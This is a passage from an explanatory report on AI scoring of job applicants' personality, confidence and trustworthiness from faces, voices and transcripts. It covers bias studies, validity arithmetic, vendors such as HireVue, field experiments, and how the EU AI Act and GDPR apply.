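Holtermann, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI*, came closest to studying trait judgements. They tested eight models on 1,370 recordings of everyday speech, averaging 12 seconds. They paired each recording of a woman with one of a man of similar age and accent saying the same words. The models had to choose which of two terms better described the speaker, such as "logical" or "emotional", or "lawyer" or "legal assistant".

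Three of the eight models showed no significant bias. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the most, with a log odds ratio of .34 for adjectives and .63 for professions. At those ratios, a model that picked the stereotypically male adjective for half of the women would pick it for about 58% of the men, and the figure for professions would be 65%. When the researchers replaced the recording with a transcript and a male or female name, the log odds ratio for professions fell from .63 to .23, so the voice had a larger effect than the name. Models that were better at recognising a speaker's gender were also more biased. Changing the pitch of a voice changed the strength of the stereotypes.

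The researchers also gave the models a man's and a woman's recording together and asked for a short profile of each speaker. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the odds of "authoritative" appearing were about ten times higher in men's profiles, and the odds of "engaging" were about six times higher in women's. "Authoritative" is close to dominance, so a model asked to score dominance might well give men's voices higher scores. The size of the effect is probably exaggerated, however, because only the voices could distinguish the two profiles.

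Bias was much smaller in a task that resembled hiring. *VIBE* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on recordings of real people, using five open-ended tasks such as suggesting hobbies, writing a story about the speaker or assessing the speaker as a senior HR manager would. The gender comparison used 91 actors who all spoke the same 12 sentences, and the accent comparison used 406 second-language speakers who all read the same paragraph. Bias was scored from 0 to 100. For two groups, the score is the percentage of one group's answers that would have to change to match the other's.

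| Task | Gender, average of 12 models | Accent, average of 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting hobbies | 14.0 | 12.3 |
| Writing a story about the speaker | 12.1 | 9.9 |
| Assessing a job candidate | 1.9 | 2.3 |

In the hiring task, five of the 12 models showed a significant gender difference and one showed a significant accent difference. Four models scored exactly zero for accent. However, the recordings were not interview answers, and a model with nothing relevant to assess may give everyone similar, bland assessments. Real answers would give a model more to praise or criticise, and possibly more opportunity for bias.

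Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Voice Behind the Words*, measured how helpful three models' replies to spoken questions were. They used voice cloning to produce 40 questions in six English accents, each with a male and a female voice, and made a second version of every question with hesitations. Each model answered all 960 recordings, and another language model rated each of the 2,880 replies from 1 to 5.

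Accent made no significant difference overall, but replies to a female Eastern European voice averaged 3.15, the lowest of any group, compared with 3.62 for a female southern British voice. When the rating model compared replies in pairs, those to Eastern European voices won 142 times and lost 192. Eighteen people who compared replies without knowing the speakers' accents also found those to Eastern European and Chinese voices significantly less helpful than those to American voices. The replies were equally polite but more generic.

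Only one voice represented each combination of accent and gender, so the differences may come from those particular voices. The researchers also did not report hesitations separately, though that result would have been the most useful for job applicants who pause a lot.

### Deaf and autistic people, people who stammer and second-language speakers

Observers often treat steady gaze, fluent speech and a lively tone as signs of confidence, but these cues can mean something else:

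- Many autistic people find eye contact uncomfortable, and some speak in a flatter tone than listeners expect.
- A person who stammers may get stuck on a word she is completely sure of.
- Signed languages use the face for grammar. In American Sign Language, raised eyebrows mark a yes-or-no question and lowered eyebrows often accompany "who" or "why", which an expression recogniser could label as surprise or anger.
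- A second-language speaker may pause to find a word and carry over the intonation of her first language.

In terms of the lens model, pausing has a different validity as a cue to confidence in these groups. Suppose a model lowers a speaker's confidence score by .15 standard deviations for each standard deviation of extra pausing. Someone whose stammer makes her pauses two standard deviations longer than average loses .3 standard deviations, however confident she is. When someone signs, a system that scores mainly the transcript has no words to score unless an interpreter speaks for them, and then it scores the interpreter's words.

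It is plausible that some groups are scored differently, but there is little measured evidence of how large the differences are. The published analyses of ChaLearn and AVI-Personality cover gender, age and ethnicity but not disability. AVI-Personality includes only native English speakers, so its results can't show how well a model would score anyone else. The closest evidence is indirect. The voice model in Hu and colleagues' system mistook slow, low-pitched speech for sadness, and some people speak slowly because of a disability.

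Pulitzer Center's *Are AI Hiring Tools Racist and Ableist?* (2023) suggests that interview software may understand people with accents or speech impairments less well. Hickman, Langer and colleagues' study partly answers this for accents but did not cover speech impairments. Hilliard (2025) interviewed neurodivergent adults about their experiences with recruitment tools. Such interviews can identify problems that developers overlooked, but measuring the effect on scores would require recordings of disabled people and independent evidence of their personalities.

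### The four-fifths guideline

Small differences in groups' average scores can become large differences in their pass rates. Under the four-fifths guideline, a rule of thumb, US regulators treat a selection method as suspect if one group's pass rate is less than 80% of the highest group's.

Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, and the second group's average is 0.3 standard deviations lower, about the size of the ChaLearn gap in openness between Black speakers and everyone else. If the cut-off passes half of the first group, it passes about 38% of the second. The ratio is .76, which is below the guideline. The same gap matters more as the employer becomes more selective:

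| Share of the first group who pass | Share of the second group who pass | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 84% | .93 |
| 50% | 38% | .76 |
| 25% | 17% | .66 |
| 10% | 6% | .57 |

A vendor could therefore report that its software meets the guideline at a lenient cut-off, while an employer using the same software could breach it by inviting only the top tenth. In the ChaLearn interview ratings, 44.4% of Black speakers' clips and 53.9% of white speakers' clips were above average, a ratio of .82. If the same gap held at a cut-off that only the top tenth of white speakers passed, the ratio would be about .64. Asian speakers had the highest rate, at 56.2%, and the ratio of Black speakers' rate to theirs is .79. The result then depends on a group that supplied only 3% of the clips.

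### Equal averages and validity

An employer could meet the guideline by choosing software that gives every group the same average score and spread. That wouldn't show that the scores measure anything, because random scores would also have about the same average in every group.

Software can also be accurate for one group and useless for another even when their average scores are equal. Suppose confidence scores correlate .40 with real confidence among fluent speakers and 0 among people who stammer, and an employer invites the top-scoring tenth of each group. The invited fluent speakers will be about .70 standard deviations more confident than their group's average. The invited people who stammer will, on average, be no more confident than the rest of their group. Both groups have the same pass rate, but among people who stammer, the most confident had no better chance of being invited than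 anyone else.

Equal averages can even be wrong. If applicants from one group have more experience leading teams, an accurate measure of that experience should give them a higher average. Psychologists who design tests therefore ask whether the same score means the same thing in each group, as *Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness in Affective Computing* (2021) explains in a case study of automated video interviews. The article criticises most research on emotion-sensing software for ignoring this tradition.

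Checking whether a score means the same thing in different groups requires independent evidence about the people in each group, such as ratings by colleagues who know them well. It also requires enough people to compare how strongly the scores correlate with that evidence in each group. If the true correlations are .40 in one group and .20 in another, a study needs roughly 300 people in each to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and few companies will have 300 applicants who stammer.

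## What happens when the scores are used in hiring and assessment?

Companies that sell interview software have largely switched from scoring faces and voices to scoring words. SHRM, a professional association for human resources managers, reported that vendors switched to ease employers' fears of discriminating against applicants. The vendor Talent Select AI, for example, estimates applicants' personality and motivation from the words in interview transcripts. Retorio, whose scores changed in the Bavarian broadcaster's test when a person wore glasses or had a bookshelf behind them, built its software on visible behaviour.

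Estimates of how many employers use such tools depend on how broadly the tools are defined. SHRM cites a survey of 1,600 human resources professionals in which 12% said they used AI-based assessments when hiring. *Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of more than 90% of employers, but for any form of AI-assisted hiring.

HireVue, a large American vendor, had over 1,100 customers and had hosted more than 40 million video interviews, according to its *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025). That total doesn't show how many were scored by software. The company's chief executive told Fortune (2021) that only about 20% of customers used algorithmic scoring, while the rest had people watch the videos.

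Another kind of product conducts the interview itself. The recruitment platform micro1, for example, has an AI interviewer that asks follow-up questions and then rates the applicant's technical skills. The main products differ in what they analyse:

| Product | What the software analyses | What it scores |
|---|---|---|
| HireVue's AI-scored interviews | Transcript | 19 job competencies, such as adaptability and communication |
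| HireVue's games | How the applicant plays | Cognitive ability, Big Five traits |
| HireVue's AI Interviewer | Sound, for its English test | Fluency and pronunciation |
| Talent Select AI | Transcript | Personality, motivation, some competencies |
| micro1's AI Recruiter | Transcript and a coding task | Job skills |
| Retorio | Video of the applicant | Personality as observers would see it |

HireVue does not name confidence, dominance or trustworthiness among its competencies, although it does name "dependability", which is close to trustworthiness. Its personality scores come from a game, not from the interview.

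Coaching is a more natural use for impression scores. A salesperson rehearsing a pitch or a student practising a presentation wants to know how she comes across, and a model trained on strangers' ratings estimates that. Microsoft's Speaker Coach for PowerPoint comments on features such as pace and filler words, and a speaker can check these comments against her own recording. A dominance score of 0.44 is much less useful to her. A bad score from a coaching tool also does her little harm, unless her manager can see it and uses it to decide on promotions.

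### Why HireVue stopped analysing faces

HireVue used to score facial movements such as smiles and furrowed brows. EPIC, a privacy group, filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, about HireVue's opaque algorithms and use of facial recognition. According to EPIC (2021), HireVue had claimed its tools could measure "psychological traits" and "emotional intelligence". EPIC called the tools unproven, invasive and prone to bias.

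About a year later, in January 2021, HireVue announced that it had removed visual analysis from its new assessments. Its chief data scientist, Zuloaga (2021), wrote in *Industry leadership* that for most jobs, visual analysis correlated far less with job performance than the other parts of the assessment did, and that it added no significant predictive power once the software had analysed the words. The announcement gave no figures, but the explanation fits the AVI interviews, where adding face and voice to the best text model barely reduced its error.

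Zuloaga told SHRM that facial movements did correlate with performance in some customer-facing jobs, where smiling might matter. But she said the software rarely needed both words and facial movements, because the two usually align closely. This is unlikely to be the only reason HireVue dropped facial analysis, since public criticism also gave it a strong reason to remove a feature of little value.

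The same announcement reported an outside audit by ORCAA, a consultancy, which found that the assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. The auditors examined one ready-made assessment for people early in their careers. Their finding about fairness does not show how well the scores predict job performance.

### What HireVue's interview score measures now

HireVue says its current method uses a speech recogniser to transcribe the answer, a language model to turn the transcript into 768 numbers, and a regression model to convert those numbers into a score for one competency. The regression model is trained with a penalty for score differences between demographic groups, which reduces those differences but makes the scores slightly less accurate.

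The labels come from about 60 trained raters. Two or three of them scored each answer on a scale from "novice" to "expert" that described the behaviour expected at each level. The software's scores correlate .69 on average with the raters' scores across 99,411 ratings. HireVue re-scored or removed answers on which the raters differed widely, which may have made the remaining scores easier to predict.

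The .69 therefore measures how well the software imitates raters. In 2021 Zuloaga described the goal as linking an interview to how the applicant would perform in the job. An employer also needs evidence of that link, which the .69 doesn't provide.

HireVue explains its scores by deleting sentences from an answer and checking how the score changes. Phrases such as "handle change very easily" raise the score for adaptability. The company argues that its model is hard to trick with keywords because it processes words in context, but a convincing story about handling change provides that context whether or not the story is true.

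### Do personality scores predict job performance?

Personality predicts job performance only weakly, even when people fill in a full questionnaire. *Big five personality traits and performance*, which combines more than 50 meta-analyses, gives correlations with job performance of .20 for conscientiousness, .14 for extraversion and -.15 for neuroticism. *A Meta-analysis of the Relationship between Cognitive Intelligence and the Big Five* (Martínez, Lado and colleagues, 2025) also describes the predictive value of standard Big Five questionnaires as small. These correlations also depend on whether people have a job at stake when they answer (Loy, Christiansen and colleagues, 2025, *Personality test validity differs between low-stakes and high-stakes employment settings*).

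Software that estimates a trait from a recording adds another weak link. Suppose its score correlates .27 with self-reported conscientiousness, which was the best result for any single questionnaire item in Zhu, Jin and Coifman's interviews. If the score is related to performance only through the trait, the two correlations multiply:

$$r_{\text{score, performance}} = r_{\text{score, trait}} \times r_{\text{trait, performance}} = .27 \times .20 \approx .05$$

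If an employer picks the top half of applicants on this score, those hired will average 0.80 standard deviations above the mean on the score. Their performance will average 0.80 × .054, or about 0.04 standard deviations, above that of all applicants. Among 50 people hired this way, about 26 will perform better than the average applicant, compared with 25 if they were chosen at random. Hiring only the top tenth helps slightly more, raising average performance by about 0.09 standard deviations.

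Extraversion is the Big Five trait nearest to confidence and dominance. In AVI-Personality, trained observers' ratings of extraversion correlated .42 with self-reports. Multiplying this by .14, the correlation between self-reported extraversion and job performance, gives an expected correlation of about .06 between the ratings and performance. For trustworthiness, misconduct at work is a more relevant outcome than general performance. Observers' ratings of honesty-humility correlated .22 with self-reports. Even if self-reported honesty-humility correlated .40 with good conduct, which would be high for a questionnaire, the ratings would correlate only about .09 with conduct.

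### When the true figure could be higher

The multiplication assumes that the score has nothing to do with performance apart from the trait. That is often false. An applicant who explains herself clearly may get a higher score for conscientiousness, and clear explanations help in many jobs. Let $q$ be the correlation between score and performance among people with the same level of the trait. Then

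$$r_{sp} = r_{st}\,r_{tp} + q\sqrt{(1-r_{st}^2)(1-r_{tp}^2)}$$

where $s$ is the score, $t$ the trait and $p$ performance. If $q$ is .10, the correlation with performance rises from .05 to .15. Almost two-thirds of it then comes from something other than conscientiousness, and the employer could probably measure verbal skill more accurately with a language test.

Observers' ratings may also contain useful information that self-reports lack. Connelly and Ones found that they predicted job performance better than self-ratings did, though many of the observers knew the person well.

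In some jobs, making a good impression is part of the work. Customers may buy more from a salesperson who seems confident, whether or not she feels confident. An impression score could then predict sales even if it were useless as a measure of personality. The employer would need to test this against sales figures, because the impression that influences interview raters can also influence managers when they rate their staff.

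Verbal skill can also mislead. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, warns that an interview may reward a way of communicating that has nothing to do with the job. A warehouse worker, for example, doesn't need to be able to tell a well-structured story about teamwork.

### The best case for automated scoring

HireVue argues that an applicant's result can depend on who interviews her and at what time of day, while software applies the same rules to everyone. Recruiters' ratings in AVI-Personality support the claim that human interviewers are inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues report a reliability of only .38 for the recruiters' overall verdict on each interview, or .58 if differences in the recruiters' harshness don't count as error.

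Employers can improve interviews without software by using structured interviews, in which every applicant gets the same job-related questions and interviewers score the answers against a fixed guide. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, re-estimated how well different selection methods predict job performance. Researchers usually have performance data only for people who were hired. Those people tend to have similar scores, which makes the relation between scores and performance look weaker than it is. Earlier meta-analyses had overcorrected for this. In the revised estimates, structured interviews were the best predictor, with a correlation of about .42 with job performance.

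Automated interview scoring has a much stronger case than trait scoring. If expert raters' scores correlate .42 with performance and the software's scores correlate .69 with the raters', multiplying the two suggests that the software's scores would correlate about .29 with performance. This estimate is generous to the software, because the .42 comes mostly from interviewers who talked to the applicants, and HireVue's raters may predict performance less well.

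| What the employer uses | Correlation with performance | Gain from choosing the top half, in standard deviations | Share of those chosen who perform above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait score, linked to performance only through the trait | .05 | .04 | 52% |
| Trait score that also picks up verbal skill | .15 | .12 | 55% |
| Software that imitates structured interviewers | .29 | .23 | 59% |
| Structured interview by people | .42 | .34 | 64% |

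The approach in the third row could still be worthwhile for an employer with 10,000 applicants and ten recruiters, who can't interview everyone. But the value comes from asking good questions and scoring the answers against the needs of the job. Turning the answers into a personality profile is unnecessary and, on these figures, loses most of that value.

Consistency alone doesn't help much either. Several interviewers' random errors partly cancel out, whereas rerunning the same software repeats its errors.

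### Field experiments with AI interviewers

Two teams have tested AI interviews on people applying for real jobs, and neither used personality scores.

For the larger experiment, reported in *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with the recruitment firm PSG Global Solutions on 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The firm randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent called Anna, or a choice between the two. Anna followed the same interview guide as the human recruiters. In every case, a human recruiter then reviewed the conversation and the applicant's scores on a language and reasoning test, and decided whether to make an offer.

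| Outcome | AI interviewer compared with human interviewer |
|---|---|
| Job offers | 9.73% of applicants, against 8.70% (12% more) |
| Applicants who started the job | 18% more |
| Applicants still employed after 30 days | 17% more |
| Applicants reporting gender discrimination | 3.30%, against 5.98% |

The firm's recruiters had predicted that the AI interviews would go worse. More lenient reviewing could explain the extra offers, but leniency alone should lower retention, and people hired after an AI interview were more likely to stay a month. Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report in their current abstract that the people hired were no less productive. They attribute the gain to more consistent interviews, which cover the required topics more reliably and draw out more information that matters for hiring.

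About 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and the agent had technical problems in 7% of interviews. Recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI-led interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. After the study ended, Jabarian took an unpaid post as an adviser to the firm.

The experiment supports the half of HireVue's argument that concerns asking questions consistently. It can't support automated scoring, because people did the scoring.

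Aka and colleagues tested automated scoring of skills rather than personality. In their first experiment, 1,108 applicants for software and data jobs completed an interview with micro1's AI Recruiter, which rated each skill on four levels from "Not Familiar" to "Senior". Some recruiters saw a report with these ratings alongside the résumé, and others saw only the résumé and an automatic matching score. Hiring managers who didn't know which group an applicant came from then interviewed the shortlisted applicants. They passed 46% of those chosen with the AI report and 29% of those chosen without it.

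The difference of 17.5 percentage points has a standard error of 8.5, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 34 points. A second experiment, with 34,493 applications for a single type of job, found a difference of 20 points with a standard error of 11.8, so chance could explain it. Aka and colleagues measured whether applicants passed another interview, because they had no data on later job performance. Two of the four researchers are affiliated with micro1.

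About 21% of the applicants who completed the interview in the second experiment listed a required skill in which the AI found no proficiency. The ratings seem sound, since an independent expert who checked 60 recordings agreed with the AI 96% of the time on whether people had any proficiency. But it is much easier to judge whether someone can write JavaScript than whether they are trustworthy, because answers about JavaScript can be right or wrong.

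About three-quarters of the invited applicants never completed the 30-to-40-minute interview. Aka and colleagues think the people who finished were mainly more motivated to find a job. They also cite an experiment by Avery and colleagues (2026) on about 3,000 applicants for American technology jobs, in which requiring a recorded interview scored by AI cut the number who continued by about 53%. The most qualified applicants and women were the most likely to drop out. An employer can therefore get a worse shortlist even if the software ranks the remaining people correctly.

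### Personality from a LinkedIn photograph

The largest study to link software's personality scores to careers used photographs. In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025) used a neural network to estimate the Big Five personality traits from the LinkedIn pictures of 96,909 graduates of American MBA programmes. Another team had trained the network on pictures from people who had also filled in a personality questionnaire. In that team's validation sample, the network's scores had correlations of .14 to .36 with the questionnaire scores. Guenzel and colleagues call this comparable to the agreement between self-reports and ratings by peers such as co-workers (.30 to .41), and better than that of strangers who have watched a short video. The comparison with peers is generous, since the network's lowest correlation is about half the lowest for peers.

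Guenzel and colleagues then weighted the five trait scores to predict pay as well as possible, and called the result a "desirable" personality. In their first job after graduating, men in the top fifth on this measure had estimated pay 8.4% higher than men in the bottom fifth. For women, the gap was 11.8%. After the researchers adjusted for race, age, attractiveness, business school and features of the photograph such as smiling, the gaps were 4.3% for men and 4.7% for women. Extraversion was the strongest predictor of higher pay. Most of the variation in careers remained unexplained.

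Guenzel and colleagues argue that a real connection between faces and personality is plausible, because genes and hormones affect both and people may grow into the character that others see in their faces. A 2026 version of their paper adds that people tend to work in occupations that value their estimated traits, and earn more when their traits and occupation match.

The pay figures are estimates, not records of what people earned. They come from a data company's model that uses factors such as employer, position, location and seniority, so two people with the same job at the same firm in the same city would get about the same estimate. The study therefore mainly shows that people with certain faces get certain jobs. Interviewers also see faces when they choose who gets those jobs. If they favour a face that looks outgoing, the photograph will predict careers even if it reveals nothing about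 personality.

Gizmodo's *We're Doing AI Phrenology Again* objects that none of the graduates took a personality test, so nobody knows whether their scores were accurate. The network's earlier validation partly answers this, but posed LinkedIn portraits may differ from the pictures people submitted for research. Richer graduates can also pay for better portraits, and the adjustments for blur and editing may not remove that advantage.

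Other critics object to the whole approach. *The Return of Pseudosciences in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes how machine learning has revived physiognomy, the old practice of reading character from the body, especially the face. *Measuring Trustworthiness or Automating Physiognomy?* (2022) makes a similar argument about an algorithm that rated the trustworthiness of faces in portraits. On this view, software that only copies people's perceptions still makes a human prejudice systematic. The objection applies directly to interview software trained on people's impressions, and greater accuracy doesn't answer it, because a system that copies the prejudice more accurately does more of the same harm.

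Guenzel and colleagues advise against using their method to screen applicants. They describe this as statistical discrimination, or judging an individual by the average of people who resemble them. Guenzel told Knowledge at Wharton that society should be careful with technology that relies on traits people can't easily change. Rejecting an applicant because her face looks introverted wrongs her equally whether or not the average is accurate.

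### One model and many employers

A biased vendor's model can affect the same applicant at every company that uses it, while a prejudiced interviewer affects the people who apply to one company.

Suppose ten employers each invite 30% of applicants. If their decisions are independent, an applicant's chance of ten rejections is $0.7^{10}$, or about 3%. If all ten use the same scoring system and cut-off, and she gets the same score each time, either all ten invite her or none do, so her chance of ten rejections is 70%. The employers send the same number of invitations in both cases, but in the second case the same people receive all of them.

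Real cases fall in between. Employers choose different competencies from HireVue's list and set their own cut-offs, and applicants usually record new answers for each job. Human interviewers also share prejudices, so their decisions aren't independent either. But if a model misreads a lasting trait, such as a stammer or an unusual way of telling a story, applying elsewhere won't help the applicant much.

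### Applicants who perform for the software

Applicants can raise their scores by re-recording their answers, as well as through coaching and AI-written answers. HireVue recommends that employers allow unlimited attempts at each question. This helps nervous applicants, but it also favours those who have the time and a quiet room to record an answer ten times. The final recording shows what the applicant can produce with practice, whereas the job may require her to answer customers on the spot.

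People who would have scored well anyway also feel pressure to change how they act. A calm applicant might force herself to seem cheerful because a friend told her that the software gives higher scores for smiling, even though the vendor dropped facial analysis years ago. She can't easily check, because applicants see much less of the system than employers do.

### Contesting an impression

An applicant can send her certificate if software overlooks her degree, but no document will disprove a low score for confidence. If the score predicts strangers' impressions, even evidence that she is confident wouldn't refute it, because strangers might well have found her hesitant.

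HireVue refers applicants who want to challenge an assessment to the employer, who can then ask HireVue how the assessment works, according to its guide for corporate customers. Applicants can also refuse AI scoring and have a recruiter rate their answers against the same scale. This is a real alternative, but they have to choose it before they know their scores. They get a feedback report afterwards if the employer has switched that option on.

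*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* summarises two studies by Zhou and colleagues, which found that applicants thought better of an organisation when a human manager reviewed a rejection by AI. This review makes rejection easier to accept, but it makes the decision more accurate only if the manager watches the interview afresh and is willing to reach a different conclusion.

### Recruiters who rely on the score

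HireVue stresses that the employer always makes the final decision. Its recommended settings hide the numerical scores from recruiters and show labels such as "top", "middle" and "bottom". Labels discourage recruiters from treating a one-point difference as meaningful, but they make two applicants with nearly identical scores on either side of a boundary look very different.

The recruiter's freedom to disagree with a score also matters only for applicants whose files she opens. With thousands of applications for one job, recruiters in Aka and colleagues' second experiment could concentrate on people who had passed micro1's threshold. The platform linked to each interview's video and transcript, but recruiters typically review only the software's report. A strong applicant with a low score can therefore be passed over without anyone deciding to reject her.

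People don't always defer to software. Jabarian and Henkel cite studies in which radiologists and fact-checkers gave AI predictions too little weight and judges often overrode recommendations. In their own study, recruiters relied less on interview scores, and more on the language test, when an AI had conducted the interview. Overriding software doesn't necessarily improve decisions. Aka and colleagues cite Hoffman and colleagues (2017), who found that managers who overrode a job-test score hired people who stayed for less time than the algorithm's choices would have.

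How much human review helps depends on what information the reviewer has that the software lacks. A manager who checks an applicant's work or phones a former employer adds new evidence. A manager who sees a "bottom" label for confidence and then watches the clip is judging the same half-minute of behaviour, and the label may influence what she notices.

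## What do the law and AI companies' rules allow?

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has the most specific rules for such software. It bans software that infers people's emotions at work or in education. It also classes software that evaluates job applicants as high-risk, so sellers and employers must meet a list of requirements. Neither rule mentions personality, so whether an employer may use a score for confidence, dominance or trustworthiness depends on what the software analyses and whether the score amounts to an emotion. The United States has no such nationwide law, so applicants there rely on state and city laws and on older rules against discrimination and lie detectors.

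### The European ban on inferring emotions

The EU ban on emotion recognition in the workplace has applied since 2 February 2025, with an exception for medical and safety uses. It also covers recruitment, according to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, because employers already have power over candidates during selection. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a law firm's blog.

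The ban exists mainly because the software is unreliable, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and because workers and students are in a weak position to refuse it. Both reasons apply about equally to personality scores, but the ban's wording doesn't cover them.

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data about the body or behaviour such as facial images. Its examples of emotions include happiness, anger, embarrassment, contempt and satisfaction. The definition excludes pain and tiredness, as well as merely noticing an obvious expression. Software that counts an applicant's smiles is therefore not an emotion recognition system unless it also infers from them that she is happy.

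### Is confidence an emotion?

Confidence isn't among the Act's examples of emotions, but the list is open-ended, and the European Commission says "emotion" should be interpreted broadly. It adds that companies can't avoid the ban by calling the result an attitude, such as "an angry attitude". If the team-leader applicant's 0.71 for confidence means that she looked and sounded sure of herself while answering, it describes a passing state, and the ban very probably covers it. Technology's Legal Edge discusses an imaginary consultancy whose interview software infers enthusiasm, confidence, stress and disengagement from the face and voice, and concludes that the ban applies.

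A vendor could reply that its 0.71 score describes a lasting trait rather than an emotion. The Act gives this argument some support. Its ban on predicting whether someone will commit a crime explicitly mentions personality traits, so the legislators knew the term and left it out of the emotion ban.

The argument is weak for software that infers emotions and uses them to score a trait. Hu and colleagues' system, for example, describes an applicant's emotions before it scores her personality. Using it on applicants in the EU looks unlawful, whatever the vendor calls the final score. The law is less clear for the many systems that only reuse networks trained to recognise emotion and never output an emotion. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that the ban may or may not cover software that infers emotions only as a secondary function.

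Retorio's defence that its software scores how people come across may not help much either. The Commission's example is of someone *showing* an angry attitude, which is close to describing an impression. But the Act refers to the emotions of the person analysed, and a prediction of what viewers would think is strictly about the viewers, so a court could accept or reject the defence.

Whether the ban covers dominance depends on which meaning the engineers used. The personality trait is probably outside the ban, but dominance as emotion researchers use the term is a measure of emotion.

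The EU AI Act's ban on inferring emotions probably doesn't cover trustworthiness scores, because trustworthiness isn't a feeling. Sincerity scores are a harder case, because whether an applicant means what she says is close to an intention. The Act's definition of emotion recognition includes intentions, but the ban mentions only emotions. The European Commission, in its guidelines, and the Dutch data protection authority interpret the ban as covering intentions too, but the Future of Privacy Forum considers the point unsettled.

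The results below are likely for software that an employer uses on applicants. They are interpretations of the text and the guidelines, not court rulings.

| What the software returns | From the face or voice | From the words alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nervous, enthusiastic | Banned | High-risk |
| Confident during this answer | Very probably banned | High-risk |
| A confident or dominant person | Unsettled, and high-risk if legal | High-risk |
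| Trustworthy | Probably legal but high-risk | High-risk |
| Sincere | Unsettled, and high-risk if legal | High-risk |

The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the bans, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

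### Face, voice and transcript

The ban covers inferences from biometric data, which includes facial expressions, gestures, tone of voice and typing rhythm but not written text. An employer may therefore use software to judge from a transcript that an applicant was nervous, but not from the tremor in her voice. The Commission's example of written text is an article, so it doesn't strictly settle the case of a transcript that software makes from a recording, although the same logic applies.

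The ban therefore does not cover vendors that switched from analysing faces to analysing words. Analysing the sound of a voice brings biometric data back into the system, but the ban applies only if the software infers an emotion from it. HireVue's English test analyses sound to score fluency and pronunciation, not emotion.

Lawyers could still dispute what "biometric data" means in the AI Act. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, uses the term only for data that can identify a person. The Commission applies the AI Act's wider definition, which has no such condition. But the Future of Privacy Forum points out that, according to the Act's preamble, the term should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR. If a court followed the preamble strictly, much emotion software would fall outside the ban, because a program can judge that a voice sounds angry without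 being able to identify the speaker.

### High-risk systems in hiring

A score that the ban doesn't cover is high-risk if an employer uses it to choose between applicants. One example in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) is software that scores applicants' written or spoken answers and ranks them for the interview stage. The Commission mentions systems that process video and sound and talk to the applicant through an avatar.

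Adding a human reviewer doesn't change the classification. The score only has to appreciably influence the decision. A recruiter who sees only a "bottom" label for an applicant is clearly working with such a system. The Act exempts minor tasks such as scheduling interviews, but never software that profiles people. If a system falls under both the ban and the high-risk rules, the ban applies.

The high-risk rules also apply after hiring. They cover software that allocates work based on personal traits, and the Commission includes personality test data among these traits. A manager who gave the best clients to staff with high dominance scores would be using a high-risk system.

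The rules are looser for coaching. The European Commission accepts emotion recognition for training staff if the results don't reach human resources and can't affect assessment or promotion. But Technology's Legal Edge points out that this exception is in the Commission's guidelines, not in the Act. It would also be hard to rely on with sales staff who are paid on commission. If an employee with poor sales sued, the company might struggle to prove that the software's results had no effect on her pay or progress.

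A practice app that an applicant chooses for herself is outside the workplace ban, but if it infers emotions, it is probably still high-risk. The European Commission classes a smart watch that tracks its wearer's mood as high-risk even if nobody else sees the results.

### What applies in December 2026

Most of the high-risk duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026, just before those duties were due to start. According to a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules in sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter will now apply to recruitment software from 2 December 2027. These sections contain the requirements for human oversight, documentation and data quality.

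| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to support staff's understanding of AI | 2 February 2025 |
| Enforcement powers of national authorities | 2 August 2026 |
| Main duties for recruitment software | 2 December 2027 |

Enforcement is uneven for now because it can start in a country only once that country has set up its authority (Data Protection Report, 2026). An employer who buys transcript-based personality scores today therefore has few duties under the AI Act, while one who uses AI to read emotions from applicants' faces already risks the largest fine.

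The Omnibus also makes it easier to process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. That could help vendors test their scores on groups the published studies left out, such as disabled applicants. The Commission's guidelines on high-risk systems were still a draft in May. Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026.

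### Automated decisions under data protection law

The GDPR has applied since 2018, regardless of the AI Act's timetable. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects. The preamble gives online recruiting without human involvement as an example. An employer may still decide this way if a contract requires it, a law allows it or the applicant explicitly consents. The applicant can then demand that a person intervene, put her case and contest the result.

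In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a score can itself be an automated decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores lenders relied on heavily. By the same reasoning, an interview score could count as an automated decision if recruiters never open the files of people who score low, even though a recruiter formally makes the choice. The right to contest the decision is less useful here than with credit, because it is much harder to disprove an impression of someone's personality than a debt.

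In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken the GDPR by using AI to read the emotions of customers and employees from their voices, and ordered it to stop analysing emotions. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the authority treated the recordings as ordinary personal data, without relying on the stricter rules for biometric data.

### American rules that reach recorded interviews

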